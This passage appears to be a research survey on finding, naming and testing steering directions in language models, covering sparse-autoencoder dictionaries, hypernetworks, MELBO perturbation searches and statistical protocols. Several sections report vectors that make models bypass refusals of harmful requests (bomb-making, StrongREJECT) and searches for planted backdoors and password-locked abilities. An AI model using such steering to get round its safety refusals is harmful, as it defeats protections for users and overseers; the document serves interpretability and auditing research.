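Reuse, however, requires a dictionary already trained for the model, and Cho and colleagues mention only two suitable collections, for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. A dictionary trained on a base model can often be used with its chat version too, as Cho and colleagues did for Gemma. Chatzoudis and colleagues instead trained their autoencoders on unlabelled pictures from the same kind of dataset they wanted to classify. A perturbation search does not need a trained dictionary and works on any model whose weights are available, but it has to be run again for each new set of prompts.

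Cheap machine-written labels further weaken the case for dictionaries. GPT-4o-mini can write hundreds of positive and negative film reviews for very little money, so a dictionary saves almost nothing on a behaviour like sentiment. Labels are expensive when examples are scarce or only an expert can judge them. But when examples are also scarce in ordinary text, the dictionary is less likely to have the right feature.

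### Spreading the labels over many concepts

In *HYPERSTEER*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) train a hypernetwork once, on a great many labels, so that later concepts need none. A hypernetwork is a network that produces parameters for another model, and here its output is a steering vector. It takes as input a description of the desired behaviour, such as using C++ syntax, and the steered model's activations on the user's prompt. During training, the steered model stays fixed while the hypernetwork learns to produce vectors that make the model's answers match given target answers.

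The training data cover about 16,000 concepts with 72 prompts each, or roughly 1.15 million examples. The target answers come from GPT-4o-mini. Sun and colleagues then tested the hypernetwork on 500 concepts that it had not seen in training:

| AxBench score (0 to 2) | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting, new concepts | 0.762 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer, new concepts | 0.608 | 0.934 |
| HyperSteer without access to the user's prompt, new concepts | 0.373 | 0.633 |
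| ReFT-r1, trained separately on each concept | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| SAE feature, by description | 0.151 | 0.191 |

The last two rows are for the original AxBench concepts, so the comparison with them is approximate. Even so, the full version scored four to five times as high as the dictionary features and, like them, needs only a description of the concept. It also scored higher than ReFT-r1, which used labelled examples of every concept it was tested on.

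The full version computes a different vector for each prompt, so it has more freedom than a fixed steering vector. The version without access to the user's prompt produces one vector per concept, which makes it a fairer comparison. It scored below ReFT-r1 on the smaller model and about the same on the larger one.

The hypernetwork saves labelled data only if it is used for many concepts. At AxBench's 144 texts per concept, its 1.15 million training examples would be enough to train separate vectors for 8,000 concepts. Sun and colleagues also found that each further gain of the same size on new concepts required multiplying the number of training concepts, and that the hypernetwork outperformed ReFT-r1 only when trained on nearly all the available concepts. As with a dictionary, the amount of training data matters less to someone who can download the trained network.

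The training concepts and the new test concepts are all Gemma Scope feature descriptions, so the results may not extend to behaviours that are very different from anything in that list. The hypernetwork therefore depends on a dictionary too, though only for the list of concepts and not for the directions.

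## What a direction found without labels represents

Researchers can name a difference-in-means vector before computing it, because they choose examples that show a particular behaviour. A perturbation search returns only a numbered list of vectors. A dictionary feature comes with a description of what activates it, but this may not match the feature's effect. In both of these cases, researchers have to add the direction to the model's activations to find out what it does. A good name should predict the direction's effect on prompts that weren't used to find it.

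### Naming a vector from its effects

The simplest way to find out what a direction represents is to steer the model with it on new prompts and read the answers. Ambiguous prompts are especially useful because the answers show which interpretation the vector steers the model towards. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* applies this method to the 32 vectors that Mack and Turner learned on Qwen-14B-Chat from one request for bomb-making instructions. On that prompt, vector 5 made the model give a crafting recipe from the video game Minecraft. The vector could have represented Minecraft, video games in general or fictional explosives, or the answer could have been a fluke.

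Mack and Turner then asked questions that make sense both inside and outside the game. When they asked how to tame a cat, the unsteered model recommended patience, treats and a quiet space. The steered model explained how to tame one in Minecraft, by finding it near a village and feeding it raw fish. It described diamond mining in terms of pickaxes and depths in blocks instead of industrial machinery. It answered every question they tried in the context of the game, which supports naming the direction "Minecraft" rather than anything to do with explosives.

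The vector also interfered with the model's knowledge of the game. When asked how to tame a wolf, the steered model recommended a bowl of raw fish, which doesn't work in Minecraft. The unsteered model, asked how to tame a wolf in Minecraft, correctly recommended bones, though it wrongly added that they come from cows and chickens. The vector's name therefore predicts the subject of the answer, but adding the vector is not equivalent to adding "in Minecraft" to the question, because the answer can be less accurate.

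A direction's name can also be too narrow. Mack and Turner call vector 2 a Dungeons and Dragons vector, but when they asked the steered model how to become invisible, it listed options from Pathfinder, Shadowrun and Cyberpunk 2020 as well as Dungeons and Dragons. "Tabletop role-playing games" would fit better.

A single answer sometimes isn't enough to show what a vector represents. Vector 9 seemed to make the model treat the original request as real, but in its next answer the model suggested weapons for "a fantasy setting". Vector 22 also overcame the refusal, and in longer conversations it tended to make the model treat the topic as a simulation. Mack and Turner conclude that both vectors work against refusal in general, each with a different pretext.

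These conclusions rest on a few conversations in a non-standard chat format. In a partial rerun with the standard format, the first four vectors included one for Minecraft and one against refusal. To test the vectors' names more widely, Mack and Turner suggest having a trusted language model write questions that explore the limits of each behaviour.

Subtracting a vector is another way to check its name. If the name is right and has an opposite, the model should show the opposite behaviour. Subtracting ten times vector 22 made the model refuse to explain how to bake a pie or tie shoes, saying these were dangerous. When vector 9 was subtracted, the model still explained how to bake a pie, but in Chinese, and declined to explain how to tie shoes because it didn't know how. The two vectors therefore differ more than their first answers suggested. Vector 22 seems closely connected to the model's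 judgement of harm, but the link is less clear for vector 9.

### Comparing a vector with known ones

A user can also compare an unnamed vector with vectors whose effects are known, such as a difference-in-means vector for refusal. A high cosine similarity suggests that the two share an effect, but a low one doesn't rule out a shared effect. Vectors 9 and 22 have a cosine similarity of zero because the search forced all its vectors to be orthogonal.

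The two vectors' effects on the target layer are much more alike than the vectors themselves. In reply to a reader's question, Mack compared these effects and found a cosine similarity of 0.52 over all tokens of the prompt and 0.87 at the marker that opens the model's answer. The average across all pairs of vectors was about 0.25, so some of the similarity probably has nothing to do with refusal. Even so, comparing the effects reveals a connection that comparing the vectors would miss.

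### Taking a vector apart

If no short name fits, the vector may combine several concepts. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, split difference-in-means vectors into simpler directions. Their method starts from labelled texts but needs no labels for the simpler directions.

1. They record the activation at every token of the answers in a positive and a negative dataset.
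2. They pair each positive activation with the most similar negative one in the same batch and subtract, which gives one small steering vector per token. The pairing is meant to cancel what the two tokens have in common.
3. They train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. It has only 16 features, about four of which are active at a time, and no decoder bias. Each difference is therefore approximately a sum of a few decoder directions with positive weights.
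4. They steer with each decoder direction, and a language model compares the steered and unsteered answers to propose a name.
5. Language models check each name against the answers to 128 further instructions, then remove directions that are irrelevant, badly named or duplicates.

In one test, the positive texts were about medical research and the negative ones were general instructions. At layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, the method found four usable directions, for cell signalling, medical treatment, research findings and disease. To measure each direction's consistency, Hiramatsu and colleagues had a language model name the main concept that steering added to each of 128 answers, then computed the average similarity between these names. The four directions averaged 0.329, compared with 0.205 for the difference-in-means vector. The method's directions were more consistent on average in seven of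 eight comparisons. In the eighth, the difference-in-means vector was already narrow and mostly produced text about cyberattacks. Part of the gain comes from the method's last step, which discards directions whose names don't fit their effects.

A second test used unsafe answers as the positive texts and safe ones as the negative. Some of the resulting directions made the model call a request illegal or withhold the details, so the "unsafe" vector apparently contained some refusal. If $v$ is that vector and $r$ a refusal direction, both of length 1, subtracting the overlap gives

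$$v' = v - \langle v, r\rangle\, r,$$

which they rescale to length 1. They then measured how fully the model complied with harmful requests on StrongREJECT, a benchmark where higher scores mean more compliance:

| Model and layer | Unsteered | Unsafe vector | Unsafe vector without refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 13 | 0.018 | 0.057 | 0.352 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 20 | 0.022 | 0.020 | 0.046 |
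| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.084 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 | 0.015 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

The effect is large in only one row, but that row is strong evidence that "refusal" was the right name for the direction, because removing the direction had the effect you would expect from the name.

The autoencoder's decomposition may not be the only correct one. When Hiramatsu and colleagues repeated the procedure with singular vectors instead, the new directions were about equally consistent, with higher average consistency in five of the eight comparisons. But many represented different concepts, such as climate change and environmental damage for the medical texts and safety precautions for the unsafe texts. A direction can therefore have a clear and stable effect without being one of the parts from which the model builds its answer. Hiramatsu and colleagues also note that the autoencoder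 directions depend on its random starting weights, the training sample and the number of features, though the concepts were broadly similar across starting weights.

The method requires many differences, so it can't be applied directly to a single vector from a perturbation search. The changes that the vector causes at the target layer on different prompts might serve as those differences, but the paper doesn't test this.

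### Hundreds of vectors that write code

The same name may also fit many directions. In *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors*, Goldman-Wetzler and Turner began with a vector of length 7 from MELBO that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer in Python. They added it at layer 8 and recorded the activations at layer 16, averaged over the tokens of one prompt. They then trained a new layer-8 vector to reproduce this average. After every training step, they removed any part of the new vector that pointed along the original or any vector they had already found.

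This model's residual stream has 2,048 coordinates, so it can hold at most 2,048 mutually orthogonal vectors. The search produced 1,558 before the rest shrank towards zero. Most of the first 800 or so made the model write code, usually in Python and occasionally in another language such as JavaScript. From about the 1,032nd vector, most answers either complied with the harmful training prompt in ordinary prose or refused it, and from about the 1,300th most were refusals. The next-token probabilities at the end of the prompt were very close to those under the original vector until about the 700th vector, then often differed widely. The code-writing behaviour also appeared on other prompts.

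The new vectors are much longer than the original. The ones tested had no effect when scaled down to length 7, and the model refused the harmful prompt as usual. The search did not penalize length, so shorter vectors with the same effect may exist.

Goldman-Wetzler and Turner discuss two explanations. The first is that the model stores common concepts in several directions, so it can use whichever one interferes least with the other concepts present. If so, more common concepts should have more vectors. The searches fit this pattern: those for code and for overcoming refusal found many close matches, while those for answering as an alien species and for writing science problems found few. But Goldman-Wetzler and Turner noticed the pattern only afterwards, and they doubt that a model would need 800 directions for code.

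The second explanation is that the vectors are adversarial, meaning they exploit how later layers respond to activations that no text would produce. Their unusual length supports this. The authors count it as evidence against this explanation that the search found more vectors for some concepts than for others, since they see no reason why an adversarial search would do so. I find this argument weak because some outputs may be easier to force than others.

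### Noisy copies or separate directions

Each of these vectors could contain a little of one true "write code" direction plus noise. Or the model could have many separate routes to the same behaviour. Averaging the vectors helps distinguish the two cases.

Suppose we steer a model by adding a two-dimensional vector to its activations, and the model writes code when the vector's coordinates sum to at least 3. The vectors (3, 0) and (0, 3) are orthogonal and both work. Their average, (1.5, 1.5), also works because its coordinates sum to 3. Now suppose the model writes code only when at least one coordinate reaches 3. The original two vectors still work, but their average doesn't, even when lengthened to (2.12, 2.12) to match their length.

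The code vectors behave more like the second case. The average of the first two sometimes produced code and sometimes a refusal. The average of the first three produced no code, and with the average of the first 20 the model refused as usual. If the vectors all worked through a single shared direction, averaging should have preserved the effect. Such a direction could explain why the vectors are so long, since 800 mutually orthogonal vectors can have a typical cosine similarity of at most $1/\sqrt{800} \approx 0.035$ with any one direction, and each would have to be long to have a large component along it.

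Mack's deep causal transcoders gave a less clear-cut result. In a transcoder trained on eight harmful instructions, 240 of the 512 vectors passed an arbitrary cutoff for making a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model comply. These vectors did not have to be orthogonal, and the mean absolute cosine similarity between pairs was 0.36. Random directions in the model's 4,096 dimensions would average about $\sqrt{2/(4096\pi)} \approx 0.012$. The vectors are therefore much more similar to each other than random directions would be, but still far from identical.

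If each vector were the same direction plus an equal amount of independent noise, a similarity of 0.36 between two vectors would mean that each had a similarity of 0.6 with the shared direction, and the average of 240 such vectors would have a similarity of more than 0.99 with it. Scaled to the same length, this average should steer at least about as well as the best individual vector. Mack found that the average steered better than a typical vector but clearly worse than the best one. The similarities between vectors also had a standard deviation of 0.19, whereas equal amounts of noise would put nearly all of them within a few hundredths of 0.36.

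A family of overlapping but distinct directions fits these results better than noisy copies of a single direction do. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the score measured only the model's preference between two opening words.

### Different dictionaries from the same data

Dictionaries raise a similar question, because training can produce different sets of features from the same activations. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of sparse autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then paired the features of the two dictionaries one to one to maximise the similarity of the paired directions. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions were both matched to the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

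Paulo and Belrose compared dictionaries trained from different starting weights. Dictionaries of about 33,000 features from the small model Pythia 160M shared 42 per cent of their features, and dictionaries of 131,000 features from Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. Across nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. Autoencoders with ReLU and an L1 penalty shared more features than those with the top-k rule. Because the features depend so much on the starting weights, Paulo and Belrose regard a dictionary as a useful way to divide up activation space rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

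Unmatched features are harder to describe on average, but many have accurate descriptions. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its nearest partner in the other dictionary was unrelated. A user who finds no feature for a concept might therefore find one in a dictionary trained from different starting weights. Agreement between two dictionaries is weaker evidence if they started from the same weights. The developers of the Gemma Scope collection told Paulo and Belrose that every dictionary in it used the same random seed.

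Good reconstructions don't guarantee stable features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on small samples with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, the reconstructions for Gemma-2-2B were already nearly as good as the reference's, but only 2 per cent of the features closely matched its features. With 50 million tokens, 29 per cent did. They also proved that, with enough data, the features will match if training finds the best solution and that solution is unique, which it may not be in practice.

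Ghosh and colleagues cite a finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that unstable features cluster in small subspaces that reappear from one training run to the next, so these features are not necessarily random. For example, one dictionary might describe a plane with directions at 0 and 90 degrees, and another might describe the same plane with directions at 45 and 135 degrees. Steering along the 45-degree direction would then add equal amounts of the first dictionary's two features.

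### Merged, split and absorbed features

Sparsity can also favour features that combine concepts. Suppose two concepts always occur together, each with magnitude 1, and their directions are at right angles. Two separate features would need activations that sum to 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them gives the same reconstruction with an activation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, which reduces both the L1 penalty and the number of active features. Steering with this merged feature would add both concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate concepts that always occur together without further assumptions.

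Absorption arises in much the same way when one concept implies another. Paulo and Belrose give an example from earlier work, in which a dictionary has a general feature for words that start with L and a specific one for the token "lion". Since "lion" starts with L, the specific feature can encode the letter too, and the general feature can stay inactive on that token. The general feature then has unexplained gaps, and adding the "lion" feature may also push the model towards words that start with L. Ghosh and colleagues found that absorption was often lower in dictionaries trained on less data, so more training data doesn't reliably help.

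Feature splitting happens when a larger dictionary replaces a general feature with several specific ones. A user who wants the general concept then has to find and combine those specific features.

### Directions a model uses and directions it responds to

A vector can have a clear name and a reliable effect and still play no part in the model's ordinary behaviour. Suppose a later layer makes a model write French whenever

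$$h_1 + 0.1\,h_2 > 5.$$

French prompts set $h_1$ to 6, and no text ever changes $h_2$ from zero. Adding either 6 to $h_1$ or 60 to $h_2$ on an English prompt makes the model write French. The two added vectors are orthogonal and have the same effect, but without steering, the model uses only the first direction.

Two tests can distinguish the two directions. The first is to measure how strongly the activations point along each direction when the model writes French without steering, which gives 6 for the first direction and 0 for the second. The second test is to remove each direction from the activations on a French prompt. Removing the first direction stops the French, and removing the second changes nothing. Goldman-Wetzler and Turner suggest the first test for their code vectors, by having the model write code many times and checking whether any of the vectors are strongly present.

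Both tests can miss a hidden behaviour. Suppose a secret password sets $h_2$ to 60. The model now uses the second direction, but the test results are the same as before unless a prompt contains the password.

In the comments under the MELBO post, one reader objected that the vectors may show how a network could be made to work instead of how it works now. They compared this to explaining a program's output with code that would have run if somebody had altered the program's memory, rather than the code that did run. They added that sticking to what the network actually does isn't always important. Another commenter expected most of MELBO's behaviours to be natural, partly because the search had found the planted backdoors.

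A third reader suggested searching for a prompt that produces the same activations as the vector, then checking whether the prompt looks like something a person might write. The search could in principle find the password in the example. The first reader doubted it would be a strong test, because a search over tokens is flexible enough to find strange prompts for many vectors.

Mack's experiments suggest that a model can have both kinds of direction for the same behaviour. Removing the average of the 240 vectors from the Qwen model weakened its refusals more than removing any single vector, although adding the best single vector had worked better than adding the average. Mack proposes that the model relies on one main direction to recognise harmful requests, while many secondary directions can change its answer only when somebody adds them.

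## Testing that a direction does what is claimed

Someone who claims to have found a "refusal vector" may mean any of four things:

1. Adding the vector changes a particular output.
2. Adding it makes the model refuse on new prompts.
3. It makes the model refuse and does little else.
4. The model itself uses this direction when it refuses.

These claims need different evidence, and one can be true of a vector when the others are not. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) tested several such claims separately for a difference-in-means vector meant to stop Qwen3-14B from agreeing with users who are wrong. Most of their tests also work for a direction from a dictionary or a search.

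### Changing an output

The basic test is to run the model on the same prompt with and without the vector, keeping everything else fixed, including the random seed. Almost any vector changes the output if it is long enough, so researchers also try random vectors of equal length.

Random directions also affect a model's output. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one random direction lowered the rate of the target category, "social", by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two steering strengths. Steering towards or away from the category moved the rate 18 to 34 points further than the random direction did. Without that control, a 7-point effect might have looked like evidence that a direction works as claimed.

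Equal length doesn't guarantee equal disturbance either. Luo and colleagues therefore adjusted the strength of each direction until it changed the next-token probabilities on neutral prompts by the same amount, a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 0.1. For small changes, the divergence is approximately

$$\kappa \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,c^2\, v^\top F v,$$

where $c$ is the strength, $v$ has length 1, and the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the model's predictions are to each direction. If $v^\top F v$ is four times as large for one direction as for another, the more sensitive direction needs only half the strength. This matching requires no labels.

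They then measured how far each direction shifted the model's preference towards the truthful answer. The difference-in-means vector shifted it by 4.23, and 320 random directions shifted it by 1.12 on average, 26.5 per cent as much. If $k$ of $B$ random directions do at least as well as the vector, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{1 + B}.$$

None of the 320 did, so $p$ is about 0.003, or 0.009 after a correction for using three kinds of control.

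A stricter control keeps the contrast pairs but randomly swaps which text counts as positive. Four of 320 such vectors did better than the original, giving $p = 5/321 \approx 0.016$, above the 0.01 threshold that Luo and colleagues had set in advance. But all four had a cosine similarity above 0.80 with the original. If every pair differed along the same line, random swaps would usually still produce a vector along that line, and rescaling it would restore the original vector or its reverse. Here, the failed control mainly shows that near-copies of the vector also work.

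Directions learned without labels have no pairs to swap, so the stricter control can instead use random features from the same dictionary or other vectors from the same search.

Reversing a vector's sign can help check whether the vector is named correctly. It also tests whether the vector merely disrupts the model, since disruption would probably have similar effects in both directions. Reversing Luo and colleagues' vector changed the shift from 4.23 to −3.90.

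### Producing the behaviour on new prompts

A direction can look better than it is when it is tested on the prompts used to find it, choose it or set its strength. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, chose layers and strengths for seven behaviours in four chat models, froze these settings and tested them on new questions. The effects on the old and new questions had a rank correlation of 0.945, so these difference-in-means vectors generalised well within each collection of questions.

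The directions may generalise less well to other kinds of prompt. Luo and colleagues repeated their experiment on three models with material from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. Only Qwen3-14B passed the test for a shift in preference towards the truthful answer. Such a shift can be too small to change the model's choice, and none of the three models passed the test for choosing the truthful answer more often.

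New prompts should also separate the behaviour from others that look like it. A model that corrects false beliefs and a model that contradicts everyone will both disagree with a user who is wrong. Luo and colleagues therefore presented each of 64 facts twice, once with a user who was wrong about it and once with a user who was right. They tested two models with two scoring methods, and steering raised the score in all four combinations when the user was wrong. In three of them, it also lowered the score when the user was right, which suggests that the vector made the model oppose the user.

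Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem, because a vector may favour an answer letter instead of the behaviour. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) reports a standardised effect of 4.94 with the original answer coding and zero with the coding reversed. This could happen if the vector pushes towards both the behaviour and the letter, and the two pushes cancel when the coding is reversed.

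Results can also depend on whether the model chooses an answer or writes one. When scored on complete answer choices, Qwen3-14B passed the mirrored test and DeepSeek-V2-Lite failed it. But when three people independently rated free-text answers, steering raised DeepSeek-V2-Lite's rate of correct facts by 17 points with mistaken users and did not lower it with correct ones. It raised Qwen3-14B's rate with mistaken users by less than 2 points. The test should therefore use the same answer format that the steered model will use in practice.

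Judges should not know which answers came from the steered model. Odd phrasing can still give a steered answer away, so they should also see answers produced with random vectors. A language model should be checked against human judges before it replaces them. Luo and colleagues had required their automatic judge to reach an average F1 score of 0.80 against the human ratings, but it reached 0.56.

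The test should also cover a range of steering strengths, because the self-disclaimer feature in Qwen3-1.7B behaved differently at each one. The strength for the main result should still be chosen using earlier prompts.

### Producing little else

No test can cover everything a vector might change. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) divide the checks into three kinds, which they illustrate with a vector that reduces needless refusals. First, the vector should leave fluency and unrelated abilities intact. Second, it should preserve related behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests. Third, it should still preserve that related behaviour when the prompts change.

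A single overall score can hide a failure. According to *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (2025), steering against social stereotypes worked as intended in pretrained models, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs.

Fluency checks can miss damage too. Some studies measure the probability the unsteered model assigns to the steered text, but *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* reports that repetitive text scores well on this measure, presumably because repetition is easy to predict. The measure can also penalise a coherent change of style. Measuring how varied the wording is, or reading a sample, helps to catch damage that probability alone misses.

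Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) is an early systematic test of side effects. The researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and politics, at strengths from −20 to 20, and tested the model's knowledge and bias. Steering between −5 and 5 had little effect on accuracy in the knowledge tests. Beyond that range, accuracy fell sharply for all 29 features.

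Even within that range, from −5 to 5, features affected more than their descriptions suggested. A feature for gender bias awareness raised the gender bias score by 10 per cent and the age bias score by 13 per cent. A feature for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percentage points, while the feature for immigration itself changed that share by only 3.9 points. Two features for neutrality and multiple perspectives had a welcome side effect, lowering bias scores in all nine categories of one test.

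The study sampled 10 answers per question, so its estimates are noisy. With 29 features and 11 types of bias, there are 319 possible comparisons, so some of the smaller unexpected effects could be due to chance. In a preliminary comparison, prompts had side effects of similar size, so such side effects may not be specific to steering with features.

Raj chooses a strength that does not lower accuracy on any of three benchmarks by more than a set limit, judged by the lower end of a confidence interval. The strength must then stay within the same limit on new benchmark questions and still produce the behaviour on new prompts. Of the vectors with a non-zero strength, 37.5 per cent passed both tests with a limit of 1 point, 72.7 per cent with 3 points and 76.8 per cent with 5.

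The low figure at 1 point may partly reflect the number of questions. Suppose steering changes 5 per cent of answers on a 1,500-question benchmark, half for the better and half for the worse. True accuracy is unchanged, but the margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.05}{1500}} \approx 0.011,$$

or 1.1 points, so this harmless vector would typically fail. On the other hand, Raj found that vectors within the budget could still damage abilities outside the three benchmarks.

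Chalnev and colleagues recorded which dictionary features changed when they added the vector, a broader check that needs no labels. It can reveal effects nobody thought to test for, but a change in a feature is not necessarily harmful, and the feature's description may be wrong.

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict which features would have side effects before steering with them. The study took 300 features from each of four models and added each feature's decoder direction at the last token of many texts. Two measures described the results. Stability is the average of

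$$\big|\cos(\Delta_i, \bar\Delta)\big|,$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the change in the model's output scores on text $i$ and $\bar\Delta$ is the mean change. It is high when a feature changes the scores in a consistent way. Collateral is the number of later-layer features that move by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the change in output scores.

The predictors included how many similar decoder directions a feature has, which features are active alongside it, and how strongly it would affect the output scores directly. A regression fitted to some of the features ranked the others. Duan then compared those it predicted to be clean with those it predicted to be messy, using 25 to 32 features per group and new texts:

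| Model | Stability: clean | Stability: messy | Collateral: clean | Collateral: messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.486 | 4.010 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.682 | 0.707* |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 | 0.214* | 0.433 | 0.450 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 | 0.212* | 0.209 | 0.281 |

\* Difference between the groups not statistically significant.

The ranking reduced collateral in Llama by about a quarter, but it improved both measures only in GPT-2-small, the oldest of the four models. Stability was low in both larger models, so even their "clean" features changed the output scores in rather different ways from one text to another.

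The main experiment used a steering strength of 1, and stronger steering may have other side effects. In GPT-2-small, the advantage in collateral effects was already smaller at a strength of 2. Such a ranking can help decide which features to test, but they still need to be tested at the strength intended for use.

### Whether the model uses the direction

Adding a direction shows only that it can produce a behaviour. The removal test described earlier replaces each activation $h$ with $h - \langle h, v\rangle\, v$ on prompts where the behaviour occurs without steering. If removing the direction stops the behaviour but preserves other abilities, the model probably uses the direction on those prompts.

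Removing a random direction is a weak control for removing $v$, because activations usually have only a small component along a random direction. In a Llama model whose residual stream activations have 4,096 coordinates and an average norm of 35, removing a random direction typically removes a component of about $35/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.55$. A better control is to remove a direction that is unrelated to the behaviour but has about as large a component in the activations as $v$ does.

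If removing a direction has no effect, the model may still use it, because other directions can compensate. This may have happened when Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen subtracted only one of their three Qwen features.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sets out what such experiments can establish. It distinguishes associations, such as a feature being active when the model refuses, from effects of interventions, such as refusals becoming more common when someone adds a vector. A counterfactual claim is about what would have happened on one particular prompt if something had been different, and an average effect is not enough to establish it.

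Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 prompts without steering and 60 with it. The vector may have turned 30 other answers into refusals, or it may have stopped all 30 original refusals and caused 60 new ones. Both raise the refusal rate by 30 percentage points, but only the first fits a vector that simply makes refusal more likely.

Researchers can tell these cases apart by running the model on each prompt twice, once with the vector added and once without. This shows the effect of adding the vector, but not whether the model would have refused a given prompt if it had recognised the request as harmful. The vector might produce refusals without changing that recognition, and removing a direction might disturb other processing too. Whether the model would have refused depends on which parts of the computation one assumes would have stayed the same.

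Joshi and colleagues call a steering vector a control handle, a weaker claim than calling it the variable the model uses. In *SteerCheck*, directions with an average cosine similarity of only 0.30 to the steering vector still had 73 per cent of its effect, so a large effect does not single out one direction. In a pilot review of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed.

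### Testing many candidates

A dictionary or a search provides many directions, and some useless ones will pass any imperfect test by chance. Suppose a test wrongly passes a useless vector 1 per cent of the time. Among 512 useless vectors, the expected number of passes is $512 \times 0.01 = 5.12$. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^{512} \approx 0.994.$$

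A researcher who reports only the best vector will therefore almost always have something to report.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. To keep the probability of any false pass at 1 per cent, each vector needs a $p$ of at most $0.01/512 \approx 0.00002$. By the formula for $p$ above, this requires at least 51,199 random directions, even if none does as well as the vector.

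Using a fresh test set is usually simpler. The researcher chooses the best of the 512 vectors on one set of prompts and tests only that vector on another. The error rate is then 1 per cent again, and comparing the vector with 99 random directions is enough to reach it. If five vectors go through to the second set, each should be tested at an error rate of 0.2 per cent to keep the overall rate at 1 per cent. If a vector fails and the researcher chooses another, the second set is no longer fresh.

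Similar vectors tend to pass or fail together. This leaves the expected number of false passes at 5.12 but lowers the probability of getting any. If the 512 vectors consist of 16 groups of 32 identical vectors, that probability falls to $1 - 0.99^{16} \approx 0.15$, but whenever one vector passes falsely, its 31 copies do too. Dozens of passing vectors are therefore weak evidence if they resemble one another. The Bonferroni limit remains valid but is stricter than necessary.

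Shuffling the group labels can account for the number of features tested and the correlations between them. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen compared feature activations between two groups of answers. They then randomly reassigned the answers to groups 200 times, each time recording the largest difference for any feature. A difference between the original groups has to exceed these maxima to count as real.

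Someone who wants a list of useful features may accept a few false ones. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) compares features with artificial copies that have no link to the task, and reports 129 discoveries with a false discovery rate of 10 per cent. The rate is an average over repeated studies, so more than 10 per cent of these 129 features could be false. The method also needs labelled data, and it tests whether a feature is related to the task, not whether it steers the model.

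Statistical corrections don't remove artefacts of the method. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends repeating an analysis on the same network with random weights. For probes, this removed some false discoveries and made many effects smaller. This check is less useful for judging steered text, because a network with random weights doesn't write coherent text.

### What planted behaviours can show

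Researchers can check a search on a model with a planted behaviour because they know what it should find. The perturbation searches described earlier found planted hateful and cheese-related responses and partly unlocked a password-locked model's mathematical ability, but they missed a planted arithmetic error. A search that finds nothing therefore does not show that a model has no hidden behaviours.

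How much a failed search should reassure an auditor depends on how often the search succeeds when there is something to find. Suppose the auditor starts with a 10 per cent suspicion that a model has a certain hidden behaviour, and the search never gives a false alarm. If it finds such behaviours 80 per cent of the time, finding nothing lowers the suspicion to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9} \approx 2.2\%.$$

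If it finds them only 30 per cent of the time, the suspicion falls only to 7.2 per cent.

Planting behaviours in a model by fine-tuning can help researchers estimate a search's success rate, but they need to plant many. A search with a true success rate of 74 per cent would still find ten out of ten about one time in twenty. The estimate also applies only to behaviours like the planted ones, and behaviours that a model learns during ordinary training may be subtler or spread over more directions.

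Researchers should run the same search on a copy of the model without the planted behaviour. If a vector produces the behaviour there too, the search may be creating it instead of finding it.

The tests need a similar check. Luo and colleagues ran their complete set of tests on a vector that makes a model continue English text in French, and it passed in two models. This showed that a strong vector could pass, so another vector's failure was not simply because the tests were impossible to pass. They also recommend adding directions with a known similarity to the target, to find the weakest effect the tests can detect.

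### A protocol

1. State the behaviour, the claim and the result that would count as failure before testing. Searching for candidates needs no behaviour labels, but deciding what counts as the behaviour needs human judgement.
2. Use separate prompts for learning, choosing and testing. Choose the vector and its strength on the second set, then freeze both. A description or a measure of impact can shorten the list of candidates without labels, but confirming which one produces the behaviour requires judged answers.
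3. On the test set, compare the vector with no steering, its reverse and at least 99 random directions. Matching their disturbance on neutral prompts needs no labels. Scoring the behaviour does, whether the judgements come from people, an answer key or a language model checked against people.
4. Hide the condition from the judges. Include prompts that separate the behaviour from its nearest look-alike, which somebody has to write or select.
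5. Check fluency, general abilities and related behaviours at the strength intended for use. Counts of repeated phrases and changed features need no labels, while benchmarks need correct answers.
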